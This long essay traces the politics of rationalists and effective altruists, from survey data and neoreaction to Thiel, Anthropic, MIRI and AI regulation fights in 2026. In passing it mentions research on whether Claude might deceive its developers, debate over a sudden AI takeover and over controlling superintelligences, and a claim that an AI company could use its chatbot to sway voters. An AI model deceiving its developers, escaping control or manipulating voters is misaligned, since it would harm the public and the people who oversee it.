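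The neoreactionary figure for 2014 comes from a separate, more detailed question. Twenty-nine people chose that label, fewer than the 41 who chose "futarchist", which means a supporter of Robin Hanson's proposal that voters set a country's goals and betting markets pick the policies. Slightly more than half of the libertarians in the same question called themselves left-libertarians. In 2024, three people chose "Reactionary".

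Alexander's blog has a larger and somewhat more conservative readership. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), 5,335 readers placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). About 59 percent chose 4 or lower, 9 percent chose 5, and 32 percent chose 6 or higher. In 2024 nearly 70 percent were on the left half of the scale, about the same as in 2017 if 5 counts as left. Very few readers like Donald Trump. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), with 5,975 respondents, put his favourability at 7.4 percent, up from 4.3 percent the year before.

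Effective altruists are further to the left. In the 2022 EA Survey, in which more than 2,700 people stated a political view, 76.6 percent were left or centre-left and 2.9 percent were right or centre-right. In 2024, the left's share was 70 percent, the right's was 4.5 percent, and 7.3 percent were libertarian. The EA Survey does not cover neoreaction, but Alexander's 2024 survey did. Among his readers who identified as effective altruists, almost half were liberals, 30.5 percent were social democrats, 15.3 percent were libertarians, 4 percent were conservatives, and five people were neoreactionaries.

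For comparison, YouGov's *Political Viewpoint poll results* found in late 2024 that 26 percent of American adults placed themselves left of centre and 34 percent right of centre. How much the rationalists differ from the country depends on whether libertarians count as part of the right. If they do, about a third of LessWrong's respondents in 2024 were on the right, much the same share as among Americans in general, though libertarians unusually outnumbered conservatives by five to one.

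All these samples are self-selected. *Demographics*, by Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, points out that many people don't respond and that the population is hidden and changing, with no complete count to check the results against. LessWrong's sample has also shrunk, from 3,083 people in 2016 to 279 in 2024, and only half of the 2024 respondents lived in the United States. Even a random sample of that size could not distinguish the small rise in libertarians since 2014 from chance. Neoreactionaries may also avoid surveys or conceal their views, but a very large number would have to do so to change the overall result, because every large sample has a left-wing majority, even though the organisers and questions differed.

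Someone who read only the comments might get a different impression. In 2017, readers of Alexander's blog who never commented averaged 4.5 on the ten-point scale, while the 45 who commented many times a week averaged 6.3. Alexander noticed the same gap in 2025, when his comment sections seemed full of people demanding the harshest possible punishments for crime, but 86 percent of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

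### Yarvin, Anissimov and Thiel's money

Neoreaction's best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. He argued that democracy had failed and that shareholders should own the state and appoint a chief executive to run it without answering to voters. He called universities and the press "the Cathedral" because he thought that together they decide what respectable people may believe. In a scheme called Patchwork, he imagined thousands of small corporate states competing for residents, who could leave any state they disliked.

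Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias in its early years and found some of his first readers there. In January 2010 he and Hanson debated futarchy in public. Hanson argued against Yarvin, but thought him worth debating when few people outside the blogs had heard of him.

Thiel's connection was financial. In 2013 Yarvin and John Burnham, a Thiel Fellow, founded Tlon to develop Urbit, software that lets people run their own servers instead of depending on large internet companies. Thiel's Founders Fund and Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, both invested in Tlon. Yarvin left in 2019.

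Thiel and Yarvin had ideas in common. In his 2009 essay on escaping politics, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Yarvin's Patchwork also resembles the seasteading plans Thiel was then funding. But Thiel's investment in Yarvin's company does not prove that he agreed with Yarvin's politics, since Urbit would have appealed to a libertarian whoever had designed it.

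*Silicon Valley's Dark Enlightenment?* (2018), a report by the British anti-racist group Hope not Hate, says that Yarvin called Thiel enlightened after visiting his San Francisco house around the time of the 2016 election. The report raises the question of what Thiel was supposed to be enlightened about. Yarvin had an obvious interest in exaggerating his influence on a billionaire.

The closest link between neoreaction and the rationalists' own institutions is Michael Anissimov, who was the Singularity Institute's media director. He left its staff in January 2013 and wrote that year for a neoreactionary blog called More Right, whose name is a pun on LessWrong. He defended hereditary monarchy and traditional social roles. Because he had spent years publicising the institute's cause, journalists looking for a connection between the two movements had a real one to cite. But the institute had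 no part in the blog, and no other member of its staff is known to have joined the neoreactionaries.

### How Alexander and Yudkowsky answered

Before he attacked neoreaction, Alexander published a long summary in March 2013 that presented the neoreactionaries' case as persuasively as he could. Isegoria, a blog that often reposts neoreactionary writing, reproduced a part that described Western society as having moved steadily left for centuries, from the divine right of kings to social democracy. On this view, critics who urge society further left are rewarded as "bold iconoclasts", while those who say unwelcome things are punished. Isegoria thought the summary passed the "ideological Turing test", meaning that a reader could not tell it from the work of a real believer.

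In October, Slate Star Codex published its rebuttal, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), which argued that neoreactionaries get history wrong. Alexander compared long-run records of violence and prosperity to show that modern societies are not in general decline. He also denied that kings provide stable government, citing the rebellions and disputed successions of hereditary monarchies. If the past was poorer, more violent and less stable than neoreactionaries suppose, they lose their main reason for wanting to restore its institutions.

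Neoreactionaries complained that Alexander had argued against a position they did not hold. In Isegoria's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), the blogger Foseti objected that he had never seen a reactionary argue that everything is getting worse. He said most reactionaries work in fields where advancement is obvious, and see progress in some areas almost every day while everything else seems to decay. This is close to Thiel's stagnation thesis, with the blame placed on democracy. In March 2014 Alexander added a note to his FAQ withdrawing his endorsement of some of it. He still thought many of its conclusions were correct, but he accepted that its first section was weak and that he had wrongly treated all reactionaries as agreeing with Anissimov.

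When a technology journalist connected LessWrong with neoreaction in November 2013, Yudkowsky replied in the comments that More Right was not an offshoot of the site. He said that LessWrong had always explicitly supported the Enlightenment, and that any neoreactionary who cited him as a supporter did so without his consent. His 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" had already discouraged partisan argument on the blog, on the grounds that people defend even bad arguments for their own side.

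That norm may have driven some neoreactionaries away. One LessWrong commenter described the movement as a piece of the "rationalist diaspora" that left because the site was a poor place to say anything politically incorrect. But people still associated LessWrong with neoreaction. Another regular said that when someone links the two, people come to the site to ask its handful of neoreactionaries about it, and the discussion persuades more outsiders that the link is real.

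### *The New York Times* and Slate Star Codex

In June 2020 Alexander deleted his blog because Cade Metz, a reporter at *The New York Times*, was preparing an article that would include his surname, Siskind. Alexander was a practising psychiatrist and wrote under his first and middle names. More than 7,500 people signed a petition asking the newspaper to leave his surname out.

People around Thiel were among Alexander's defenders. Lewis-Kraus wrote in *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media*, an article for *The New Yorker*, that technology investors made Alexander a "mascot and a martyr" in their own quarrel with the press. Eric Weinstein, a managing director at Thiel's investment firm, said of the affair that "activism has taken over". They were united by hostility to the newspaper, which did not require them to agree with Alexander or Yarvin about politics.

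Alexander published his own name in January 2021 and resumed blogging at Astral Codex Ten. In February, the New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021) reported that Thiel had given money to Yudkowsky's institute and invested in Yarvin's company, and that neoreactionaries had taken part in discussions on Slate Star Codex. Each statement is true. Together they suggest that the blog helped carry Yarvin's ideas to powerful investors, but the article offered little evidence for that. It quoted Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist in Lausanne who studies online communities. He feared that extremist views were reaching the technology industry through blogs of this kind, but he had not measured any such effect. Thiel could also ask Yarvin about his ideas directly, so he did not need Alexander to learn them.

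In his reply, Alexander objected most strongly to a sentence saying that he had aligned himself with Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for writing about race and intelligence. Alexander said that his post agreed with Murray about poverty, and that the newspaper had made it look like agreement about race. The post was indeed poor evidence of Alexander's views on race, though the subject did come up on his blog. In 2017 he asked readers for their opinion of "human biodiversity", a term generally used to mean inherited differences between groups, including races. The average answer was 2.7 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint of 3, so many readers must have been favourable.

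Even some of the newspaper's natural allies disliked the article. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) considered the far right's ties to technology magnates a serious subject, but called the article "a mess" that relied on implication. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* argued that the article misinformed readers. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* counted about half a dozen separate disputes, including whether the newspaper should have named Alexander and whether it had misrepresented his blog. It complained that some participants found it useful to mix these disputes up.

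Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, took the article's real thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed in the sense that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he considered the benefit worth the risk. The 2017 survey offers a rough test. People who had read the blog for more than two years averaged 4.7 on the ten-point scale, and those who had read it for less than a year averaged 4.3. The difference is small, and both groups were left of the midpoint. Alexander guessed that he had simply attracted extra conservatives in the years when he wrote more about the far right.

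Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* objected more broadly that, after nearly a decade of Slate Star Codex, technology companies had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Trump from their platforms, so the blog could hardly have had much success in spreading right-wing ideas to their leaders. This argument was good in 2021 but became much weaker in 2024, when Andreessen and Elon Musk both endorsed Trump. Their endorsements still don't support the article's thesis, because Alexander publicly opposed Trump in 2016 and 2024, and more than nine in ten of his readers did not have a favourable opinion of Trump.

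### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, who was once a longtermist, make a deeper criticism. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven views that they treat as one bundle:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism, the libertarian transhumanism of the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is coming and that people should help it to go well
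- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority

In an April 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the 20th century. Their history begins with the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and later presided over Britain's Eugenics Society. The Extropians revived transhumanism, and people who met on their mailing list went on to found or inspire the later movements. Much of the money also came from the same few donors.

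In the second part, Gebru and Torres say that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that, as a result, AI systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers avoid accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how AGI became the industry's dominant goal.

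There is evidence for parts of the claim that rationalists belong to the political right. In 1996 Nick Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and said the message did not represent his views. Rationalists are also unusually interested in measuring and ranking intelligence. Scott Alexander's survey and LessWrong's both ask for respondents' IQ, and the reported averages are about 138 and 137 respectively.

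The historical link to eugenics is too weak to support the rest of the argument. Eugenicists helped develop many respectable ideas. John Maynard Keynes was a director of the Eugenics Society, and economists do not judge his theory of unemployment by that. The historical eugenicists' worst crime was to let governments decide who could have children, whereas most transhumanists want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves. Gebru and Torres can reply that people may also show contempt for disabled people through private choices, but that argument depends on what people believe and do now, and the history adds little to it.

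In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It groups Yudkowsky, who wants governments to ban superintelligence, with accelerationists who have transhumanist hopes and want to build it as fast as they can. The charge that talk of safety is a way to avoid accountability may fit a company that sells AI while warning about it, but it does not fit MIRI's draft treaty, which would subject every large computing cluster to inspection. Gebru and Torres themselves recommend that researchers stop trying to build an all-knowing system and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. MIRI's treaty would allow much the same kind of work.

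The acronym TESCREAL does, however, describe Thiel's giving between about 2005 and 2013 remarkably well. He gave money or speeches to most of the movements it lists. A critic who looked at the donors and guest lists of those years would have seen one movement. Its members have since split over whether anyone should build AGI, the question Gebru and Torres care about most.

### The opposite charge

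The tech right thinks effective altruism belongs to the left. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" as an enemy alongside "sustainability", "social responsibility" and "tech ethics", and treats them all as products of one campaign against technology. Thiel also grouped Yudkowsky and Bostrom with Greta Thunberg. Critics have made the same charge against Anthropic, which has many effective altruists among its early staff and backers.

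The charge is largely correct about how effective altruists vote. In the EA Survey, left-wing respondents outnumber right-wing ones by about fifteen to one. The movement's largest donors have also favoured Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, gave about $20 million with his wife, Cari Tuna, to efforts to defeat Trump in 2016. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of Joe Biden's biggest donors in 2020, although he later said he had secretly given Republicans about as much as Democrats.

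But these facts do little to explain why effective altruists worry about AI. Yudkowsky came to fear superintelligence in the early 2000s, when he was a libertarian who expected nothing useful from governments, so the fear cannot have begun as a pretext for regulation. Much of what effective altruists fund also fits poorly with a left-wing programme. They rank charities by results per dollar, encourage some graduates to take high-paying jobs in finance so that they can give more away, and fund campaigns to loosen building rules. Socialists have long complained that the movement seeks donations from billionaires without questioning why billionaires exist.

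The survey numbers may understate the distance between effective altruists and the American left. Respondents live in many countries, and one participant on the EA Forum argued that much of what respondents call "left" would count as centre-left, or even moderately right-wing, in France or Sweden. A researcher who works on the survey replied that the results do not vary dramatically between the countries with the most respondents, and that at least about 35 percent in each choose plain "left".

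### Tolerance and influence

Rationalists are more willing than most people on the left to listen to writers whom others shun. Many regard this as a principle, because a community that refuses to hear an argument cannot discover that the argument is right. As a result, people with repellent views also find a polite audience. In 2024 effective altruists argued for weeks about Manifest, a forecasting conference whose guests included Richard Hanania. It was held at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by the team behind LessWrong. Hanania had published racist articles under a pseudonym when he was younger and had since disowned them. One critic on the EA Forum doubted that he had changed much, and thought Alexander's review of Hanania's latest book was almost naive about his views on race.

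This kind of openness can help a fringe movement without converting the people who debate it. Yarvin gained readers and intelligent opponents, and neoreactionaries gained a summary of their views that was clearer than most of their own writing. Some people must have become neoreactionaries after encountering the ideas on a rationalist blog, but nobody has measured how many. The surveys suggest that they either were few or soon stopped thinking of themselves as part of the community.

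Neoreaction's later influence owes more to Thiel's circle than to the rationalists. Talking Points Memo's *Thiel, Silicon Valley and the Rise of Tech Neo-Reaction* argues that such thinking has deep influence in Silicon Valley, and attributes a good part of it to Yarvin. JD Vance, whose Senate campaign Thiel financed, cited Yarvin on a podcast in 2021. Vance and Yarvin both knew Thiel, so Vance could have come across Yarvin's ideas without reading a rationalist blog.

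Even within that circle, it is hard to separate the influence of the ideas from the influence of Thiel's money. In *What is it about Peter Thiel?*, a profile in *The New Yorker*, Wiener (2021) examined his mystique and ended with a simpler possible explanation, that "when money talks, people listen". The Talking Points Memo article makes a similar argument and describes Thiel's ideas as half-baked. If they are right, Yarvin's most valuable connection was to an investor. The rationalists had been receiving Thiel's money for longer, but they never took up the politics that he and Yarvin shared.

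## Where do the two sides stand in politics and business in 2026?

Thiel and the effective altruists are political opponents, yet Thiel's venture fund owns part of Anthropic, the AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism. Thiel says effective altruists have misled many people who build AI. David Sacks, one of Thiel's oldest friends and an adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to get regulations that favor it. MIRI wants Anthropic to stop building its most powerful models, and so do some conservatives who dislike Thiel's whole industry.

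### What Thiel said in Aspen and Nashville

On 30 June 2026 Thiel debated the political scientist Francis Fukuyama at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado. The organisers let journalists take notes but not record. Walters (2026) covered the event for CNN in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, and Antena 3's *Peter Thiel spune că Papa e „agent comunist chinez”* is a long Romanian version of that report. Thiel called Anthropic a liberal and "woke" company, credited it with winning the AI race, and predicted that it would rig the 2028 elections for the Democrats. CNN noted that he offered no evidence. Anthropic declined to comment and pointed to its recent post on election integrity and political even-handedness.

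He seems to have used "rig" to mean propaganda, not fraud at the polls. He said Anthropic would use its advanced models to overwhelm anything Elon Musk could do for the other side through his social network, X. A company with a chatbot used by millions of voters could in principle sway some of them, but nobody has shown that Anthropic has tried.

Thiel brought up Anthropic as an example of something he considers healthy about the United States, where technology companies are centres of power that compete with Washington. He said he preferred this to the situation in "Rome or Russia", and he did not conclude that anyone should restrain the company. The same preference for rival powers makes him fear a world state, and it gives him a reason to welcome Anthropic's success even though he dislikes its politics.

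Thiel was harsher in Nashville, where he gave four closed lectures on the Antichrist in September and October. *Politico*'s newsletter Decoded obtained recordings of the first two and reported on them on 8 October. According to Tuddenham's account of the report, Thiel said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". In 2023 he had told Sam Altman much the same about Yudkowsky and OpenAI's staff. The wording of the Nashville remark is more certain than that of the Aspen remarks because *Politico* had a recording.

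Many AI workers are afraid of what they are building. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned in 2026 and wrote that colleagues there believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". But "brainwashed" implies that the movement caused this fear and that the fear has little basis in evidence. Some were already worried and chose an employer that shared their concern. Others had no connection with effective altruism. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI after decades of worrying very little about it.

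### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic has extensive and mostly public ties to the movement. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues from OpenAI founded the company in 2021. Daniela, its president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, who joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

Anthropic's early money came from people in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz invested in it too. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in 2022, with about $500 million from FTX. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold that stake in 2024.

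Several Anthropic employees have backgrounds in one community or the other. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of the company's AI model, Claude, was an early member of Giving What We Can, the pledge organisation that Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded. Evan Hubinger, who studies whether Claude might deceive its developers, came from MIRI.

Effective altruists also had a formal role in governing Anthropic. The company gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson, who later became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. But the trust has appointed directors from outside the movement, including Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

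Anthropic's leaders play down its connection to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term, and thought it somewhat outdated. Many effective altruists found this hard to take seriously because she is married to Karnofsky. She may have been describing her own beliefs accurately, since many people dropped the label after FTX collapsed, but she did not mention how much the movement's donors had helped the company.

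The donors matter much less now. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion, more than 40 times the total of those first two rounds. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue led the round. Effective altruism explains a good deal about who started Anthropic and why its staff talk about extinction, but most of the capital now comes from investors who want a return.

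### Thiel's stake in Anthropic

One of those investors is Founders Fund, which Anthropic named among five firms that co-led the February round. *Founders Fund raises $6B after burning through $4.6B in under a year* (Dina, 2026) reports that the firm contributed $1.25 billion, its first investment in Anthropic. The $1.25 billion is nearly 770 times what the Thiel Foundation gave MIRI.

Founders Fund's $1.25 billion bought about a third of 1 percent of Anthropic, which the round valued at $380 billion. Dina describes the stake as roughly 4 percent of the company, but that is Founders Fund's share of the money raised in the round. The stake is far too small to control Anthropic, though it was a big bet for Founders Fund, which put more than a quarter of a $4.6 billion fund into it. By May, private trades in Anthropic's shares implied a value of more than $800 billion, which would have doubled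 the investment in three months.

It is unclear how much Thiel influenced the decision. He had kept his distance from the DeepMind deal, and someone else may have championed Anthropic. But Thiel and other Founders Fund managers and employees put $1.5 billion of their own money into the firm's newest fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thiel's Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026).

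The fund that bought the Anthropic stake also invested in OpenAI, which Founders Fund has backed several times, and in Cognition, which makes an AI programmer. It put $1 billion into Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons whose co-founder Trae Stephens is a partner at Founders Fund. Outside the fund, Thiel's main AI interest is Palantir. Palantir and Amazon began offering Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies in November 2024, before Founders Fund bought its stake in Anthropic.

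His hedge fund, Thiel Macro, has been less consistent. It sold all 537,742 of its shares in the chip designer Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel dumped Nvidia and invested $45 million into Microsoft and Apple*. The fund then reported no American shares for two quarters. *Thiel Macro Rebuilds an Eight-Name 13F Around Power and Amazon* (2026) lists holdings of $418.7 million in eight companies as of 30 June 2026. The largest was $118 million of Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic. More than half of the total was in companies that generate or supply electricity, including $3.7 million in X-Energy, which designs nuclear reactors. Data centres need a lot of power, so this looks like an indirect bet on AI, though it also fits Thiel's view that the world has neglected energy since the 1970s.

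In late October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Founders Fund, which Thiel co-founded, will profit if the sale goes well, although Thiel accuses Anthropic of planning to rig an election.

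### Vance

Thiel's most powerful protégé is JD Vance, who worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel co-founded, before entering politics. The Atlantic's *Peter Thiel Is Taking a Break From Democracy* reports that Thiel gave more than $10 million each to the 2022 Senate campaigns of Vance and Blake Masters, his co-author on *Zero to One*. Thiel then refused Trump's request for a similar sum and promised to give nothing to politicians in the 2024 race.

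Vice President Vance set the administration's tone on AI at a Paris summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Still, he does not dismiss safety. That May he told Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by several writers close to the rationalists in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he did not know, because China might continue and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

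He is also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he said that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe the terrible dangers of AI, and he worried that hasty rules would benefit the companies already in the lead. A libertarian economist could make the same argument, which doesn't depend on any view about Yudkowsky or the Antichrist.

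Thiel's influence on the government is easy to overstate. Qubit's *A világ egyik legbefolyásosabb techmilliárdosa szerint az Antikrisztus egy rossz amerikai elnök* (2026), a Hungarian account of his lectures, reports that in late September he described Trump's second administration as full of people who were loyal but not very clever. On 12 October he told his Nashville audience that the United States should not have gone to war with Iran. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Vance publicly blamed the war for the defeat. Thiel and Vance now agree about the war, but many Republicans shared that view by then, so their agreement is weak evidence that either man persuaded the other.

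### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has known Thiel since they were students at Stanford. He edited *The Stanford Review* after Thiel, wrote a book with him that attacked multiculturalism on campus, and was PayPal's chief operating officer. In December 2024 Trump chose Sacks to oversee policy on AI and cryptocurrency.

In August 2025 Sacks wrote that the "doomer" story had turned out to be wrong. In that story, he argued, the leading AI would improve itself and leave every competitor behind, but several companies' models had remained close to one another. This is a fair test of one version of the fear, the sudden takeover that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, and the evidence in 2025 favored Hanson. It is less relevant to whether anyone can control such systems, because several competing superintelligences could be as dangerous as one.

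Two months later Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend the rules of their industry to their own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that only they can afford to meet. Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most matters, and quoted Vance approvingly on the need to encourage useful applications of AI and limit harmful ones. In June 2026 the hosts of All-In, a podcast that Sacks presents with three other investors, discussed whether Amodei's call for government oversight would eliminate competition, according to Shortform's *Anthropic's Fable Backlash, Nationalizing AI, Inflation Heats Up & California's Broken Elections* (2026).

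In November Amodei set out a more detailed plan to pace the development of frontier AI. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" too.

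Sacks's argument has some historical support, since established companies in many industries have favoured licences and inspections that kept newcomers out. An AI company preparing to sell shares would benefit from fewer competitors, and a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over billions of dollars in revenue.

The waiting period, though, doesn't fit the charge well. It would apply first to whichever company reached the next level first, and that company's rivals could use those months to catch up. If Anthropic is winning the race, as Thiel says, it would have the most to lose. The plan might still protect the few leading companies as a group, which could be why Altman and Musk backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Whether it does will depend on the details of a bill, especially how large a company or a training run must be before the rules apply.

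Founders Fund owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if Sacks is right that the plan would protect the leading AI companies, Thiel is opposing rules that would make him richer. If the plan would instead slow those companies down, his opposition protects his investments.

Within weeks of Anthropic's February funding round, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was ending the company's government contract. The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, an interview with a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, reports that he also intended to designate it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Thiel's political allies were trying to punish a company in which Founders Fund had just invested $1.25 billion.

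### Anthropic's critics among those who fear AI

People who fear AI disagree sharply about Anthropic. The company argues that somebody will soon build very powerful AI, so it is better to have cautious developers at the frontier, where they can study the strongest models and show others how to make them safer. MIRI rejects this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think a careful company would fail as completely as a careless one, perhaps a little later, and the treaty they propose would end the large training runs on which Anthropic's business depends. They also think a respected company that warns of extinction but builds the technology anyway makes the warnings harder to believe.

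It is hard to tell whether Anthropic has sped up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several months before Anthropic offered Claude to the public, which suggests that the commercial race would have begun without Anthropic. But Anthropic earns billions from AI and often has the best model, so its competitors have a strong reason to hurry.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, declared in a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while trying to build it first, and that in February it dropped its promises to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The usual argument for dropping such promises is that a company that pauses alone lets a less careful one take the lead. Thiel and Vance make much the same argument about the United States and China.

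More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. These groups want opposite things, but a researcher who thinks Anthropic should stop building AI and an accelerationist who thinks it should stop asking for regulation can both call it hypocritical. The range of signers is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it doesn't show that they agree about what governments should do.

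The organisation behind it, the Center for AI Safety, also shows why "effective altruism" is a poor guide to who is on which side. The center has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's AI company, a competitor of Anthropic. People funded by the movement have been eager to attack Anthropic, the most successful company it helped to start, so the movement presumably has not brainwashed them.

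### Conservatives against AI

Thiel's political side is divided too. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, confronted Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026) quotes Miller describing the AI industry as "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". He said people in the industry wanted mass unemployment and regarded humanity as a mere "bootloader" for artificial superintelligence, meaning a small program that starts a larger one.

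Miller has taught a course on effective altruism and writes often on the EA Forum. He shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger from AI and many of the populist right's views of the people causing it. He also used "transhumanist" as an insult, although both Thiel and Yudkowsky came to AI through transhumanism.

Senator Josh Hawley, whose earlier campaigns Thiel helped fund, told the same conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". That month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI to the government for testing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports building it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, signed the statement alongside Hinton.

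These conservatives object to AI for reasons most rationalists do not share, such as its effect on religion and the family. Yet they may be useful allies for MIRI, whose case for a treaty depends only on people wanting to survive. They also do not fit Thiel's description of AI's opponents as secular globalists, since a Christian nationalist who wants Congress to restrain AI is unlikely to want a world government.

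Both groups can make use of public opinion on AI. According to Mother Jones, the Pew Research Center found in November 2025 that more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. The Christian entrepreneur Will Manidis complained to the magazine that the tech right had failed to produce "a coherent apologetic", a reasoned defence like those theologians make for their faith. Thiel attempts one in his lectures, which give Christians a religious reason to support technology, but many of the Christians who have answered him publicly disagree with him.

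### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry funded two opposing campaigns in 2026. Leading the Future, the largest political group in the field, opposes heavy regulation. Its funders include Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Its main opponent, Public First Action, supports regulation and received $40 million from Anthropic. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First Action, so the donation is weak evidence that Anthropic is simply working for the Democrats.

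The two groups fought most openly over a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a candidate and former Palantir employee, had written the state's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish their safety procedures and report dangerous incidents. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent millions of dollars against him. An affiliate of Public First Action supported him, but he lost. The New Republic counted 15 Democratic primaries in which the industry's group had intervened.

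The donors don't divide exactly into Thiel's side and the rationalists' side. Lonsdale belongs to Thiel's circle, but Brockman runs a company that rationalists helped to staff, and Thiel's fund owns shares in Anthropic. The donors' positions on regulation match their companies' strategies more closely than their old friendships.

AI itself decided few votes. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll by *The New York Times* and Siena in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue. Money can still have an effect, because politicians are freer to listen to donors on an issue that few voters follow closely. Money can also make them afraid to propose a bill like Bores's. The change of majority may matter more in 2027. A few days before the election, Greg Casar, the Democrat whom Yudkowsky and Soares's book had persuaded, said his party would summon the heads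 of AI companies to Congress if it won the House.

### China

Competition with China is the administration's most important argument against slowing down, and Thiel uses it too. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV called in May 2026 for the world to "disarm" AI through stronger international regulation. Thiel argued at Aspen that Americans might listen to the pope but the Chinese would not, so Leo would slow only the American side. He therefore said that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", apparently without realising it. In Berlin in September he called Leo "a useful idiot for the CCP", according to *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that supports the pope. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder and former Thiel Fellow, spoke at the encyclical's launch.

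The argument about China is reasonable against unilateral restraint, but it does not apply to MIRI's treaty, which would bind China too. Thiel would oppose such a treaty even more strongly, because an agreement between the two great powers to control AI is close to the world government he fears. China is therefore not his main reason for rejecting a halt. Vance's answer to Douthat was mainly about China, and he might consider a halt that Beijing had verifiably accepted, so he and Thiel might disagree if China offered one.

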